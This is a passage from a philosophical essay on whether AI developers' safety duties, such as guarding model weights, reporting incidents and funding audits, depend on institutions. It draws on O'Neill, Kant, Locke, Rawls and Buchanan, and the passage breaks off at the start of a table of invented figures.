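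Rettig (2022, *Defending the “claimability objection” from non-conventional arguments*) makes three objections to Collins's proposal on O'Neill's behalf. Billions of people lack the time, education or information to deliberate as Collins asks. A right to food should entitle its holder to more than a procedure. And because people can't see into each other's minds, they can't tell who has deliberated properly and who has violated the right.

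Collins has already granted much of the second objection, since she denies that there is a human right to food. She answers the third with the analogy of a detective who snoops around someone's home without good reason. The owner may never find out, but the detective has still violated the owner's right to privacy. Rettig replies that we know what snooping looks like, whereas we can't observe a person's deliberation. This makes it hard to enforce Collins's right against individuals, but it doesn't show that the right doesn't exist.

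Rettig's first and third objections are weaker against a large company. It can pay people to deliberate, and their deliberation leaves test results, emails and minutes that an outsider could read. So although Collins wrote about poverty, her idea may fit an AI developer fairly well. The people whom a model might endanger could have a right that the developer consider the danger and act on what it concludes. But that would not give them a right to a safe model, because a developer could think carefully, choose a weak precaution and still have done all that their right requires.

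### Five duties in AI safety

O'Neill's asymmetry suggests a test for AI safety duties. If no law, contract or accord had assigned the safety work, and someone suffered because it wasn't done, could we still say who had failed?

A company that releases a model it knows will help amateurs make biological weapons has failed in its duty. Every developer can comply with the duty not to release such a model without anyone first dividing up the work. Assigned roles would matter only for investigating or punishing a release. It is harder to say what the duty covers, because nearly every capable model gives some help to some criminals, and a company can avoid knowing about a danger by not testing for it. Etinson's worry about abstraction therefore applies even here, though it is clear who bears the duty.

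A company that holds a model's weights has to guard them even if nobody has assigned it that duty. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Guarding them takes staff and money, so it can seem like a duty to provide a service. But the company has to do it for the same reason that the owner of a tiger has to lock its cage.

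The duty might even count as negative on Tomalty's definition, by which a person can fulfil a negative duty by omission alone, because a company that can't guard dangerous weights can refrain from producing them. The case is less clear if the thief works for a foreign intelligence service, since perhaps no company could keep such a thief out by itself. One could say the company shouldn't have trained the model. One could also say a government should help protect it, but then somebody has to assign that job to a particular agency.

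Incident reporting combines two duties that should be treated separately. If a model breaks into a clinic's network, its developer owes the clinic a warning, and nobody has to work out who should warn whom. Reporting the incident so that other developers can avoid the same failure is harder without an institution, because the developer has to know who collects reports, which near misses count and how quickly to report them. Publishing everything would remove the need for a central office, but it could help attackers exploit weaknesses that other developers haven't fixed yet, so there is a good case for letting an institution decide who hears first.

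A duty to pay for outside audits depends much more on assignment. It seems fair for developers to pay, because they create the risk and make the profit. But an auditor may go easy on a client who can replace her, which is a reason for someone else to pay. It might also be more efficient for a government to employ one team to test every company's models. If no audits took place, we could say that something had gone wrong without knowing who should have paid.

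Someone could object that a developer should prove its model safe before releasing it, and must therefore pay for the proof. This treats the audit as a condition of release, much as guarding the weights is a condition of holding them. The comparison is imperfect because unguarded weights are dangerous in themselves, while a model that the developer's own staff have tested well may be safe without an outside audit. The objection is stronger if companies can't be trusted to test their own products, which people disagree about.

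The duty to stop another firm's unsafe release is second-order, and it is the clearest case of a duty that needs assignment. Rivals, suppliers, employees and governments might all be able to act, but none of them is obviously the one who must. Until the duty is assigned, each has the imperfect duty that Sen ascribes to the onlookers. An engineer at the firm could warn its board, for example, and a competitor could publish evidence of the danger. Forcibly preventing the release would also require legitimacy. A rival has no right to shut down the firm's servers, just as the father at the roadside has no right to collect a speeding fine.

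Even here, some agents have duties that nobody needs to assign. A company that rents computers to the reckless firm would be helping with the release, so it has its own duty of restraint. Proximity could also make an imperfect duty definite. If only one of Genovese's neighbours had been awake, that neighbour would have had to call the police. Similarly, an outside tester who alone knows about a serious danger, and could prevent it with a phone call, can't reasonably leave the call to someone else.

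Assigning a duty also achieves little if the assigned agent can't fulfill it. Rettig makes this point against Pogge, who holds that people's human rights are claims mainly on the institutions that govern them and secondarily on their fellow citizens. Rettig argues that after the 2010 earthquake destroyed 15 of Haiti's 17 ministry buildings, it was empty to say that Haitians could claim food from their government. A law requiring an agency to stop dangerous AI releases would be similarly empty if the agency had no way to test a model.

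Collins gives the example of two bystanders who can save a drowning toddler only if they work together. Neither has a duty to save the toddler alone, because neither can. But each should take steps towards cooperating, since the other will probably respond and together they are likely to save the child. The example suggests that if companies and governments could build a competent agency only by working together, each should already be taking steps towards it, even though nobody has assigned them the job.

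## The argument that only a public authority can settle what a norm requires

A developer and its critics might agree that the developer has to test its models before release, and still disagree about whether a particular model passed. Immanuel Kant thought that such disagreements reveal a problem with all rights in a world without government. If two people disagree about where one person's right ends, and one of them settles it by his own judgement, he imposes his will on the other. Only a public authority that acts for both can settle the matter without doing that.

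Kant made this argument in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* describes him as holding that every rational being has an innate right to freedom, and that everyone has a duty to enter a civil condition, roughly a society under common laws, to realise and preserve that freedom.

The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein reconstructs the argument in "Three Defects in the State of Nature", a chapter of *Force and Freedom* (2009). He finds three separate problems in a state of nature, a condition without public institutions. People can't put others under new duties just by claiming property. They lack assurance that others will respect what they have claimed. And they can't settle disputes about how a right applies to a particular case, which is the problem that bears most directly on safety norms.

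### A stream that moved

Suppose two farmers, Ana and Ben, settle on opposite sides of a stream in a country with no government, and agree that the stream divides their land. One winter a flood moves the stream twelve metres into Ben's side, and they disagree in good faith about who owns the strip it crossed. Ana says the boundary is the stream, so the strip is now hers. Ben says they meant the stream where it was when they agreed.

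A more detailed agreement would have helped, but the farmers could still have disagreed about how to apply it. They might, for example, have adopted the rule English and American courts generally follow, that a boundary moves with a stream that shifts gradually but stays put if the stream suddenly changes course. If the stream then took three weeks to move, they could disagree about whether that was sudden. Ripstein takes from Kant's theory of knowledge the general point that somebody has to use judgement at some stage. If people needed a further rule to apply any rule, they would need another to apply that one, and so on forever.

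Suppose two farmers, Ana and Ben, disagree about where the boundary between their land lies. Ana can judge for herself whether her own pears are ripe, but a boundary limits both of them, so if her judgement fixes it, Ben's land ends wherever she thinks it does. Ben might give in because the disputed strip is small or because Ana could force him to, but then what he owns depends on his patience or her strength. Ripstein holds that neither farmer has an "obligation of right" to yield, meaning one that the other may enforce. Kant says that a single person's will can't serve as a compulsory law for everyone.

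The problem would remain even if both farmers were good people. Kant insists that "however well-disposed or favourable to right men may be", each would still do what seemed right to him. Kind neighbours might agree to split the strip, but their agreement would be luck, and the next flood could end it. More information wouldn't settle the matter either, because no surveyor could discover where the boundary "really" runs after the flood.

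The farmers lack a court. A court's decision would be final even though judges make mistakes, because the court would have what Ripstein calls omnilateral authorization, the authority to decide in the name of everyone, including the loser.

### Provisional rights

Kant holds that Ana and Ben can have property before they have a court, but only provisionally ("provisory" in the old translation). Their holdings count as property in expectation of a public law that will confirm them. He argues that if nobody had even a provisional claim, there would be no duties about property, and so no obligation to leave the state of nature and set up a court.

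Provisional rights are weak in practice. On Ripstein's reading, Ana may use force to keep what she is physically holding, because anyone who took it would have to interfere with her body. If she goes to market and a stranger moves into her barn, she has no right to drag him out. But according to Kant, she has a right to make anyone with whom she has such a dispute join her in setting up a common authority.

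Kant also says that the laws of property have the same content before and after there is a state, but one of his own examples suggests that a court can change who must bear a loss. A man caught in the rain borrows a cloak, and a thief steals it. Kant thinks that by ordinary reason the borrower must bear the loss, and that everyone would find it absurd if he merely reported the theft. Yet a court will make the lender bear it unless the two had agreed otherwise, because a judge can't rely on guesses about what either of them silently assumed.

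Unlike acquired rights, people's rights over their own bodies don't depend on anything they have done. Ana has a right that Ben not hit her, and she may fend him off whether or not there is a court. Ripstein concludes that this right is not provisional, but its limits can still be unclear. For example, it is unclear whether I wrong you if I shout and startle you at the edge of a cliff without touching you. Two strangers can also each believe, in good faith, that the other is attacking, and each will then use force in what he takes to be self-defence. In a state of nature, nobody has the authority to decide which of them was wrong.

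This exception is important for AI. A person's right not to die from a pathogen that a model helped someone make is a right over her own body, so on Kant's view developers must respect it even before a regulator exists.

### A developer that marks its own test

Outsiders have disputed how AI companies interpret their own safety frameworks, but an imaginary case makes it easier to assume that everyone is honest. Suppose a developer's policy forbids it to release a model that makes novices more than 1.5 times as good at building a biological weapon as they would be with a search engine. The developer gives 40 volunteers a harmless stand-in for the laboratory work. The 20 with a search engine complete 30 per cent of the steps on average, and the 20 with the model complete 43 per cent, or 1.43 times as many, so the model passes.

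But one volunteer in the model group left after ten minutes without completing a step. If the company excludes him, the other 19 average just over 45 per cent, the ratio is 1.51, and the model fails. The policy doesn't cover volunteers who quit. It makes sense to count him because real criminals give up too, but also to leave him out because he hardly used the model.

The company chose the threshold, ran the test and must now rule on the result. Kant divided the comparable powers of a state among a legislature, an executive and a judiciary, and he called a government despotic if it both made the laws and carried them out. Ripstein explains that if officials can change the rules to suit a particular case, there is only force, not law. The company would do something similar if it adopted a rule about quitters after seeing which rule let it release the model, even if the rule was a good one.

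Safety norms share the central feature of the boundary dispute, which is that somebody has to exercise judgement and other people's security depends on the result. Ripstein applies the argument to injuries as well as land. He says I owe you the care of a reasonable person, not just my best efforts, because otherwise your right would depend on my abilities and opinions. A developer that promises to release only models that *it* considers safe has likewise offered the public no more than its best efforts.

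But Ana's claim to the strip would give Ben a new duty to keep off it, whereas the company's threshold doesn't require the public to do anything. Kant's worry about how one person's act can put duties on everyone else therefore has little force here. The public's complaint is that the company has decided how much danger they will live with.

The company and the people its model might endanger are also on less equal terms than the farmers. Ben can see the stream and argue about it, while most of the people at risk will never hear about the volunteer who quit. If Ana and Ben both kept off the strip until they could agree, each would lose a little grazing. If the company waits, it loses money and its customers go without a useful product, but the people at risk are safer. It would be odd to treat the doubt as favoring both sides equally and let the company release the model.

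Finally, the company isn't really in a state of nature, because it operates in a country whose courts can decide after an injury whether a developer took reasonable care. But it may lack a public body that sets the threshold and rules on the test *before* release, and in that respect its position is much like the farmers'.

### Locke's answer

John Locke, writing about a century before Kant, was much more confident than Kant that people without a government could know right from wrong. In *Second Treatise of Government*, he argued that anyone who consults reason can learn the law of nature that "no one ought to harm another in his life, health, liberty, or possessions". He thought this law was as plain as the laws of states and possibly plainer, since legislators use complicated language to disguise their private interests.

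Locke also thought that anyone may enforce the law of nature. The victim of a wrong may demand compensation, and everyone else may punish the offender as far as is proportionate for "reparation and restraint". He admitted that many readers would find this strange, but he pointed out that a king may punish a foreigner for a crime committed in his country, even though the foreigner never consented to the king's laws. Locke asked where the king's right could come from, if not from a right that every person naturally has.

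For Locke, government is a remedy for the "inconveniences" of the state of nature, where people lack a settled and known law, an impartial judge, and enough power to carry out a just sentence. They therefore hand over their right to punish when they join a political society. The father who tries to collect a speeding fine outside the school is wrong on Locke's view too, but only because he has already given that right to the state.

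The philosopher John Simmons is the best-known modern defender of this position. In a passage that Ripstein quotes, he argues that there is nothing mysterious about one person imposing duties on everyone else, since people do so when they make a will, take over a public tennis court or register a patent. He adds that people limit each other's freedom by buying a rare stamp that others were saving for, or by leading a group of children along a quiet trail.

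Ripstein answers that wills, public courts and patents all depend on public institutions, so they can't show what people could do without any. Buying the stamp or leading the hike disappoints others but gives them no new duty, since they already had a duty not to interfere with a stamp that belonged to someone else. This answers the examples fairly well, but Simmons could reply that claiming land works the same way as buying the stamp, because everyone already has a general duty to respect what others have fairly claimed. Ripstein would then have to show why a duty that continues while the owner is away is different in kind, which is hard to do without assuming Kant's view.

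A safety norm can hold whichever of them is right about land, because people don't acquire the right not to be endangered by enclosing land. The disagreement that matters for safety is whether natural duties are clear enough to apply without a judge.

### Clear violations and close ones

Essential Scholars (2022), in an introduction to Locke, gives an example in which no judge seems necessary. Abe and Bea live alone on an island, and Abe tries to enslave her. Bea may use force or deception to stop him. If he succeeds, she may escape, take compensation from him and punish him.

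Kant would agree that Abe is in the wrong. Ripstein says that someone who "disagrees" with the ban on murder doesn't create a real dispute about rights, only a practical danger that others may have to contain by force. The same goes for a developer that released its model because a rival was about to release one, even though the developer's volunteers had completed 90 per cent of the steps with the model. It couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody had authority to interpret its policy.

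The two views differ on what happens after the wrong. Ripstein argues that in a state of nature Bea can defend herself but has no enforceable right to compensation, because Abe would have to pay her with things, and nobody there has conclusive title to things. Locke's view that she does have such a right is more believable. It may take a court to decide how many goats Abe owes Bea for a year of slavery, but he owes her some even before a court decides.

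Close cases support Kant because people can disagree about them without the bias or lack of study that Locke blames for mistakes about the law of nature. Bias is a danger when a company stands to earn a fortune if one volunteer counts. But two statisticians given the results without being told whose model it is could still disagree about the volunteer. Neither would have misread the law of nature, which forbids harm but has no rule about people who leave experiments early.

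A modern Lockean might say that the company is free to choose any reasonable answer when the law of nature doesn't determine one. That would be acceptable if there were only one such choice. But the company also decides how long the volunteers have, how skilled they are, whether the model's safeguards are on and what ratio is too high. It could make a reasonable choice each time and always favour release. The company would then be deciding the total risk, although other people would bear most of it.

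Private enforcement is also dangerous in close cases. A rival might conclude that the model failed the test and knock the company's servers offline to protect the public. The company, which sincerely believes that the model passed, would treat this as a criminal attack and fight back. The two would be in the same position as Ripstein's two strangers. Locke says that whoever judges wrongly must answer to the rest of mankind, but in a state of nature the rest of mankind would have the same trouble deciding who had judged wrongly.

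Locke sees a danger that Kant underrates. Locke answered the claim that government cures the bias of people who judge their own cases by saying that absolute monarchs "are but men", and that a man who commands a multitude and judges his own case is worse than the disorder he replaces. Kant separates the powers of the state, but he allows citizens only to complain about an unjust ruler, never to actively resist. A government that buys AI models for its army, or races another country to build them, has its own stake in the test results, so giving it the final word would replace one interested judge with a more powerful one.

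Kant's argument therefore weakens the separability claim most when the claim is about a norm's content. The duty not to endanger people exists without an authority and already condemns the worst conduct. In close cases, though, there may be no line between permissible and impermissible conduct until someone draws it, so an authority does more than help people see where the line is.

### Building an authority, and waiting for one

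Kant's main conclusion is that people who can't avoid affecting one another have a duty to leave the state of nature and join together under public laws. He does say that people who fight over property in a state of nature do each other no wrong, but he immediately adds that they are "in the highest state of wrong" for being willing to remain in a condition where nobody's rights are secure. His argument therefore doesn't imply that a company without a regulator may do as it likes.

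For an AI company, this would mean supporting some public body with the power to set thresholds and rule on tests, and accepting its rulings even when they go against the company. The company could still oppose a bad bill, just as Ben could object to a judge who was Ana's brother. But it couldn't consistently fight every proposal for a public authority and then defend its own thresholds by saying that no authority had set any.

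The duty of restraint in the meantime rests mainly on the right people already have over their own bodies. Kant's idea of provisional right adds some guidance on how to exercise that restraint. If a claim holds only in expectation of a later ruling, a person who relies on it shouldn't make the ruling pointless. Ben could reasonably graze sheep on the disputed strip, but he shouldn't dig it up and sell the gravel. Similarly, a developer that offers a model through its own servers can withdraw it if a regulator later decides that it failed the test, but nobody can recall the weights once they are published. The developer should also keep full records of its tests, including the case of the volunteer who quit, so that a later judge can examine them.

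This argument extends Kant's work but does not appear in it, and it leaves many questions open. Restraint also has a drawback, since an unreleased model can't help anyone. The argument works best for close cases where the possible harm is severe and permanent, and it gives little reason to hold back a spreadsheet assistant with minor bugs.

### Whether an industry body could decide

A public authority may take years to establish, and companies might try to fill the gap with their own standards body or with outside auditors, as the White House accord does. Ripstein's account implies that neither could fully replace a public authority. A private association has only the powers its members give it, and members can leave when their aims change. Even if its rules benefit everyone, that doesn't give it the right to impose them on people who never joined.

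Locke would agree about the limits of such a body, because he held that nobody can transfer more power than he has. A developer has no right to decide for a clinic owner how much danger she must accept, so it can't pass that right to an auditor by signing a contract. But Locke would probably think better of the auditor than Kant would. If bias is the main problem, an auditor who really is independent of the company removes much of it.

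Kant's standard may be too strict to be useful here. People use AI models across borders, and an American regulator doesn't act in the name of people in Ghana or Peru any more than an American company does. Kant thought states were in a state of nature with one another. Until there is a world authority, which few people expect or want, any institution that rules on AI will be partly one-sided.

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a more attainable standard in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), which deals with bodies such as the World Trade Organization. For them, a legitimate institution must have the right to make rules, and people must have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, that doesn't depend on the merits of each rule. They don't require the institution to be fully just or democratic, because withholding support until it is would deprive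 people of the good an imperfect institution can do.

Buchanan and Keohane ask first whether democratic states continue to consent to the institution. They then ask whether it avoids serious injustices, provides benefits that a feasible alternative would not, and follows its declared aims and procedures. It should also give outsiders enough reliable information to judge all this and to challenge its goals. They treat these as considerations that strengthen or weaken a claim to legitimacy, so an institution can fall somewhat short on one and still deserve support.

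An AI standards body could meet some of these criteria reasonably well. It would be unlikely to commit grave injustices just by publishing test procedures, and it could offer a benefit while governments lacked the staff to write their own procedures. That benefit would shrink once a competent regulator was available. The body's integrity would depend on its record. If it promised independent audits but let members choose lenient auditors, it would lose much of its claim to deference.

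Consent and openness would be harder to secure. A president's presence at a signing is weaker than the continuing consent of many democracies, and it gives people elsewhere no voice. If only the company's board sees the auditor's findings, outsiders can't tell whether she counted the volunteer who quit, let alone argue that she should have left him out.

A body could reasonably expect developers to accept its rulings if it published its methods, gave seats to people outside the industry and set its rules before anyone saw the results. It would be better placed than a single company to decide what happens when a volunteer quits. But its rulings would be provisional, much like Ana's and Ben's holdings, because a legislature could overrule it and the clinic's owner could dispute its answer in court.

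## The case that the right rule depends on who will apply it

A hospital might let a senior anaesthetist use their judgement to choose a patient's morphine dose, but make a newly qualified nurse follow a chart. Both rules exist because too much morphine can kill and too little leaves the patient in pain. They differ because the anaesthetist makes fewer mistakes. More patients would die if the nurse had the same freedom, and patients with unusual needs would suffer if the anaesthetist had to follow the chart.

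Some philosophers accept that the basic reasons for many moral and legal norms may not depend on institutions, but deny that those reasons single out a rule before we know who will apply it, with what information and under what checks. They think institutions matter because the same rule has different results when different people apply it. Unlike Kant, they don't have to claim that a dispute has no answer until a public authority gives one.

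### Rawls on punishing the innocent

Rawls's *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) used this idea to defend utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most good overall. Rawls distinguished justifying a practice from justifying an act within it. He used "practice" to mean an activity whose rules define its roles, moves and penalties, such as a trial or a game.

Suppose a boy asks his father why J is in jail. The father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, his father will talk about protecting good people from bad ones. The father justifies J's sentence by what J did in the past, as a judge must, and justifies prisons by their future effects, as a legislator should. Rawls thought both sides in the long-running debate about punishment had a point, because guilt justifies the judge's sentence and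 good effects justify the institution.

The philosopher E. F. Carritt objected that utilitarians would have to approve of hanging an innocent man. If a very cruel crime became common and nobody could catch the criminals, framing someone might frighten them into stopping. Rawls replied that Carritt never said who would do the framing. Rawls considered it crucial to know "who is to decide such matters, and by what authority", because a utilitarian has to judge the institution that gives someone this power.

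Rawls described an institution he called "telishment". During a crime wave, senior judges may arrange the trial and conviction of an innocent man if they think this would be best for society, after consulting the chief of police, the minister of justice and a committee of legislators. It is hard to see who could check these officials, since the scheme works only if they deceive everyone else. Citizens would not know whether a convicted man was guilty or had been telished, or whether they would be next. The threat of punishment would also deter much less, because people could be punished whether or not they had committed a crime. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism was very unlikely to justify telishment.

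Carritt and Rawls applied the same principle of utility, but Carritt applied it to one hanging by an unnamed and apparently all-knowing "we", while Rawls applied it to a power that real officials would hold for years. Rawls's defence therefore makes the innocent man's safety depend on the officials' failings. If they never misjudged a crime wave and never let the secret out, most of Rawls's objections would disappear, but many people would still think that the man had a right not to be hanged. Rawls knew that his opponents wanted to add such rights to the utilitarian principle, but he set the question aside.

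He made a similar argument about promises. A person who breaks a promise can't defend himself just by saying that breaking it was best on the whole, because people make promises to give up that option so that others can plan. The practice does allow some excuses, such as that keeping the promise would have had extremely severe consequences.

Rawls contrasted the rules of a practice with rules of thumb. A doctor who has often found it best not to tell dying patients the truth might adopt that as a maxim but drop it when a patient seems different. A batter can't treat the three-strike rule that way. If he asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on this occasion, people will assume he is joking. Striking out exists only within baseball, so someone swinging a bat alone in a field can't strike out.

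Some safety norms concern things that can happen without an established practice. For example, a model can break into a clinic's network whether or not anyone has written rules about it. Failing a safety evaluation, like striking out in baseball, is possible only once somebody has defined the rules, in this case the test and the pass mark.

### Principles made for a practice

Practice-dependence is a more ambitious version of Rawls's idea. It holds that the content and justification of a principle of justice can depend on the practice it regulates. Its best-known defenders are Andrea Sangiovanni, in *Justice and the Priority of Politics to Morality* (2008), and Aaron James, who has applied it to international trade. To find the principle, a theorist works out what the practice is for, then asks what terms its participants could reasonably accept given that purpose. For example, countries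 trade to become richer, so James asks how they should share the gains, a question that wouldn't arise between countries that had never traded.

Slavery also has a purpose, but nobody should derive principles of fair treatment from that purpose. A defender of practice-dependence can reply that the method applies only to morally acceptable practices. That seems right, but then the judgement that slavery is unacceptable must come from outside the method, as the argument from criticism implies.

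The method also fits safety norms badly. It is meant to establish what participants owe one another, but patients at a clinic that a model might attack aren't participants in AI development in any useful sense. The method might help determine how developers should share the cost of a common testing laboratory.

### Wars that someone will check afterwards

Allen Buchanan's argument about preventive war relies more on the mistakes people make than on the purpose of a practice. A state starts a preventive war to avert an attack that is neither under way nor imminent. Most just war theorists condemn such wars, though many allow a state to strike first when an attack is imminent. In his book *Institutionalizing the Just War* (2018), Buchanan argues that how leaders decide whether to go to war can affect which principles about starting wars are valid.

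Buchanan begins by denying that waiting matters morally in itself. If a state may strike an enemy who will attack in the next moment, it isn't obvious why it could never strike one who will attack next year. *Grasping neither war nor peace* (Banta, 2018) quotes him as saying that the enemy may already be "wrongfully imposing a dire risk". Preventive war is so dangerous because evidence about distant threats is poor and leaders have reasons to exaggerate it. Both problems are worse under some procedures than under others. A flat ban could therefore be right for leaders who answer to nobody but wrong for leaders whom others can hold to account.

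On this view, asking whether the ban is valid in general is a mistake. Rubin (2019), in *The Institutionalised Morality of War*, quotes Buchanan's proposal that philosophers should assess "norm/institution packages" instead of norms in isolation, and should stop writing as if just war theory were a theory for the state of nature.

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Buchanan and Keohane designed such a package. Suppose the leaders of one country believe that a neighbour will have a biological weapon in three years. Before attacking, they would have to make a contract with a diverse group of states, then present their evidence to the UN Security Council and agree to let an impartial body evaluate the war afterwards. If the evaluators found no weapons programme, or found that the attackers had used far too much force, the attackers would face sanctions.

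The scheme also penalises states that wrongly oppose action. If the weapon turned out to be real, they could face sanctions, and Banta notes that those who stayed out might have to pay for reconstruction. If the Security Council blocked the war, the war's supporters could take their case to a coalition of democratic states, which would hold its own reviews before and after any action.

A leader who expects inspectors to arrive has less reason to invent a threat, but that may not be enough to stop her. Lister (2011), in *Are Institutions and Empiricism Enough*, objects that Buchanan largely assumes that institutions can solve the problem of evidence and then asks what remains of the case against preventive war. He argues that a government that wants a war will withhold intelligence, and that a group of governments can be as foolish as one. Buchanan would also exclude states with recent records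 of serious human rights violations, but Lister thinks this would rule out nearly every state likely to use the scheme, including the United States. Because even a "pinpoint" attack will almost certainly kill civilians, Lister wants near-certainty that it is necessary, and he doubts that any institution could provide that.

Honest leaders would also have trouble judging how much harm a war will do. Banta's survey of the debate cites David Rodin's point that wars tend to escalate in ways that make even careful, good-faith estimates unreliable. Banta also considers whether the new rules, had they applied to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, would have reduced the harm that followed by enough to make the invasion proportionate. He concludes that the rules do too little about what happens after a government falls.

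Buchanan replies that these critics assume the incentives leaders have now, which his institutions are meant to change. He adds that the risk of setting a bad precedent is a reason for great caution, but not a conclusive reason to forbid every preventive war. Henry Shue, who criticizes the proposal in other ways, thinks such a regime could greatly ease the fear of surprise attack that drives rivals towards war.

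Another objection would apply even if the evaluators were excellent. Lee (2005), in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal*, holds that force is generally not a last resort when the expected aggression hasn't begun. A review board can improve the evidence that a country will attack, but the country still hasn't attacked. If people become liable to be attacked only through what they have done, using force against them preventively is wrong however good the review procedures are.

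Much of this criticism doesn't challenge Buchanan's conditional claim. A flat ban could be the wrong rule for properly accountable leaders even if nobody knows how to make leaders that accountable. David Luban accepts the proposal's general direction but observes that the institutions it requires don't exist and may not for the foreseeable future. If he is right, Buchanan's own reasoning supports keeping the ban for now.

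### The deep morality of war

Jeff McMahan agrees with Buchanan that better institutions would justify different rules for war, but he doesn't think they would change what is right and wrong in war. In *The Ethics of Killing in War* (2004), he distinguishes the "deep morality" of war from its laws. People design laws for a purpose, whereas morality, he writes in *Laws of War*, "is what it is, whether it 'works' for us or not".

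The law lets soldiers on both sides kill each other, regardless of who started the war or why. McMahan thinks they don't both have a moral right to do so. A young Polish man who enlists after the Nazi invasion has done nothing to lose his right to life, and putting on a uniform doesn't mean he consents to being shot. He might wear it to draw fire away from civilians, as a parent might distract a predator from her child. A German soldier who follows every rule of war still wrongs him by killing him.

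Nevertheless, McMahan would not change the law yet. Most soldiers believe their own side is in the right, so both sides would use any permission the law gave to the just side. He thinks it could occasionally be permissible to kill a civilian who bears heavy responsibility for an unjust war. But a law allowing this would be disastrous, because armies fighting unjust wars would claim the permission too, and probably more often.

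The gap could narrow if an impartial court ruled on wars as they began, because soldiers could then find out whether theirs was legal, and the law could start to treat the two sides differently. McMahan makes this point, citing Buchanan. McMahan (2007) similarly describes some familiar principles of just war as sensible accommodations to the institutions we have, and says these principles will lose their force as those institutions improve.

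McMahan and Buchanan both think that the right *law* depends on who will apply it, but they disagree about whether the valid moral principle does too. This is partly a dispute about words, since Cohen would have called the part that changes a rule of regulation. But they could still disagree about a leader who knows for certain that an attack is coming next year and can't reveal how she knows. McMahan could say that the law rightly forbids her to strike, although she might wrong nobody by striking. Buchanan could say that she is an unchecked leader, and that the valid moral principle for such leaders forbids the strike.

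The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates three questions: what the law should be, what people morally ought to do, and what they should do all things considered when the two conflict. When the leader faces the third question, she should remember that many leaders who felt as sure as she does were wrong, so her confidence is weaker evidence than it seems to her. This will usually be enough reason to obey the ban, though it doesn't show that a strike would wrong the people who were planning the attack.

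In *Laws of War, Morality, and International Politics*, Shue (2013) doubts that ordinary morality can supply the rules for war. He argues that people with moral commitments can respect the laws of war only if those laws don't depart radically from their basic morality, yet the nature of war forces any workable rules to depart from it considerably. He adds that international politics requires the same rules for all parties. McMahan answers that there is only one morality and that war differs from other conflicts in scale and complexity. Shue seems right that soldiers can't follow a rule that requires them to judge each enemy's responsibility in battle. But this doesn't show that the Polish soldier has lost his right to life, though his killer's ignorance may excuse the killing.

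Adil Haque, as Rubin describes his view, holds that the laws of war should help soldiers do what morality requires. A law may therefore differ from morality if soldiers come closer to doing what morality requires by obeying the law than by trying to follow morality directly. The chart for the inexperienced nurse passes the same test.

Jeremy Waldron worries more about how criticism affects rules that already work. In *Civilians, Terrorism, and Deadly Serious Conventions* (2009), he considers the suggestion that the ban on attacking civilians is just a useful convention. As his title suggests, a convention can still be deadly serious. A driver who ignores the convention of driving on the left, for example, can kill a family.

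Waldron (2018), in *Deep Morality and the Laws of War*, adds that people must be able to apply the laws of war amid fear, confusion and violence, so some rules will look crudely technical to a philosopher. He also warns that these laws are fragile, and that critics may weaken them without supplying anything that works better. McMahan can accept most of this, since he opposes changing the law now, but the objection is harder to answer for someone who has a replacement ready.

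Buchanan's main complaint is that other philosophers ignore institutions, but Lars Vinx argues in *Institutionalizing the Just War?* (2007) that Buchanan does the same. Vinx points out that the principle allowing war only against an actual or imminent attack is already a legal rule within an existing system for regulating force. It serves as a constitutional principle for a society of equal states committed to peace. According to Vinx, Buchanan ignores this system and treats the principle as a safeguard against miscalculation and manipulation in an imaginary state of nature.

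This is a good objection to Buchanan's comparison of unchecked leaders under a ban with accountable leaders under a more permissive rule. States moving from the first arrangement to the second might weaken the ban before the new checks worked. The coalition of democracies would also give some states a power over war that others lacked, which damages the equality that Vinx thinks the ban protects. Buchanan could count these losses against his package, and he would still be assessing norms together with institutions, as Vinx's argument also requires.

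### Legal rights that copy nothing

McMahan wants the laws of war to come as close to morality as institutions allow, but Buchanan doubts that matching morality should always be the aim of law. In *Reply to Talbott, Ackerly, Kelly, and Risse*, Buchanan (2017) summarises his book on rights in international law, *The Heart of Human Rights*. He rejects what he calls the Mirroring View, that a legal human right is justified only if it has the same content as some moral human right, spells one out in more detail or helps to realise one.

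Buchanan thinks that legal rights can serve many moral aims, and that realising a matching moral right is only one of them. A state might give every resident a legal right to vaccination because it stops epidemics, for example. No single resident's interest in a vaccine may be important enough to require a national programme, but the combined interests of millions could be. (This is an illustration of his point, not a case from his reply.)

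Buchanan also thinks that human rights law has two main functions: to secure the conditions of a decent life and to affirm that everyone has equal status. A female executive who earns somewhat less than men in the same job can still have a decent life, and so could Swiss women before they had equal political rights. When Martin Luther King had to explain to his daughter why she couldn't go to an amusement park, his complaint was that the exclusion marked black people as inferior, not that it deprived her of a basic need. International law forbids such treatment, and Buchanan argues that we can't explain why if we think the law exists only to guarantee a minimum of welfare.

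Someone who holds the Mirroring View could reply that the executive and King's daughter had a moral right to equal treatment, which the law copies. These examples therefore do more to show that the law has a second function than to refute mirroring. The vaccine is a better counterexample. A defender could still invent a moral right to fit every good legal one, but then the view would rule nothing out. Buchanan says that almost everything else important in the book still holds if his attack on mirroring fails.

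Buchanan still says that human rights law needs a moral justification, because people wield power through it. He also accepts that some moral rights don't depend on law, institutions or culture. He denies only that a legal right must be based on one. This weakens one use of O'Neill's objection. Even if nobody has a moral right to an outside audit of an AI developer until someone assigns the duty to pay for it, a legislature could have good reasons to create a legal right to one. It could also let academic researchers study commercial models because everyone gains a little from what they learn, though no researcher was wronged by lacking access before the law existed.

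Buchanan suggests that treaties should separate statements of rights from guidelines for carrying them out, since the guidelines should change with circumstances while the rights stay the same. A safety law could likewise have one part that sets a lasting duty not to endanger people and another that sets testing methods.

### One model in ten

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a rule can change while the values behind it stay fixed. Suppose that one new AI model in ten is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm, and withholding a safe one does 5, because people go without something useful. Releasing a safe model does no harm, and neither does withholding a dangerous one.

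There are two possible assessors. One works for the developer and wants the release to go ahead. He misses half the dangerous models, but he never raises a false alarm. The other is independent. She misses 10 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 per cent of the safe ones. For every 100 models, the possible rules have these results:

| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models withheld | Average cost per model |
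|---|---|---|---|
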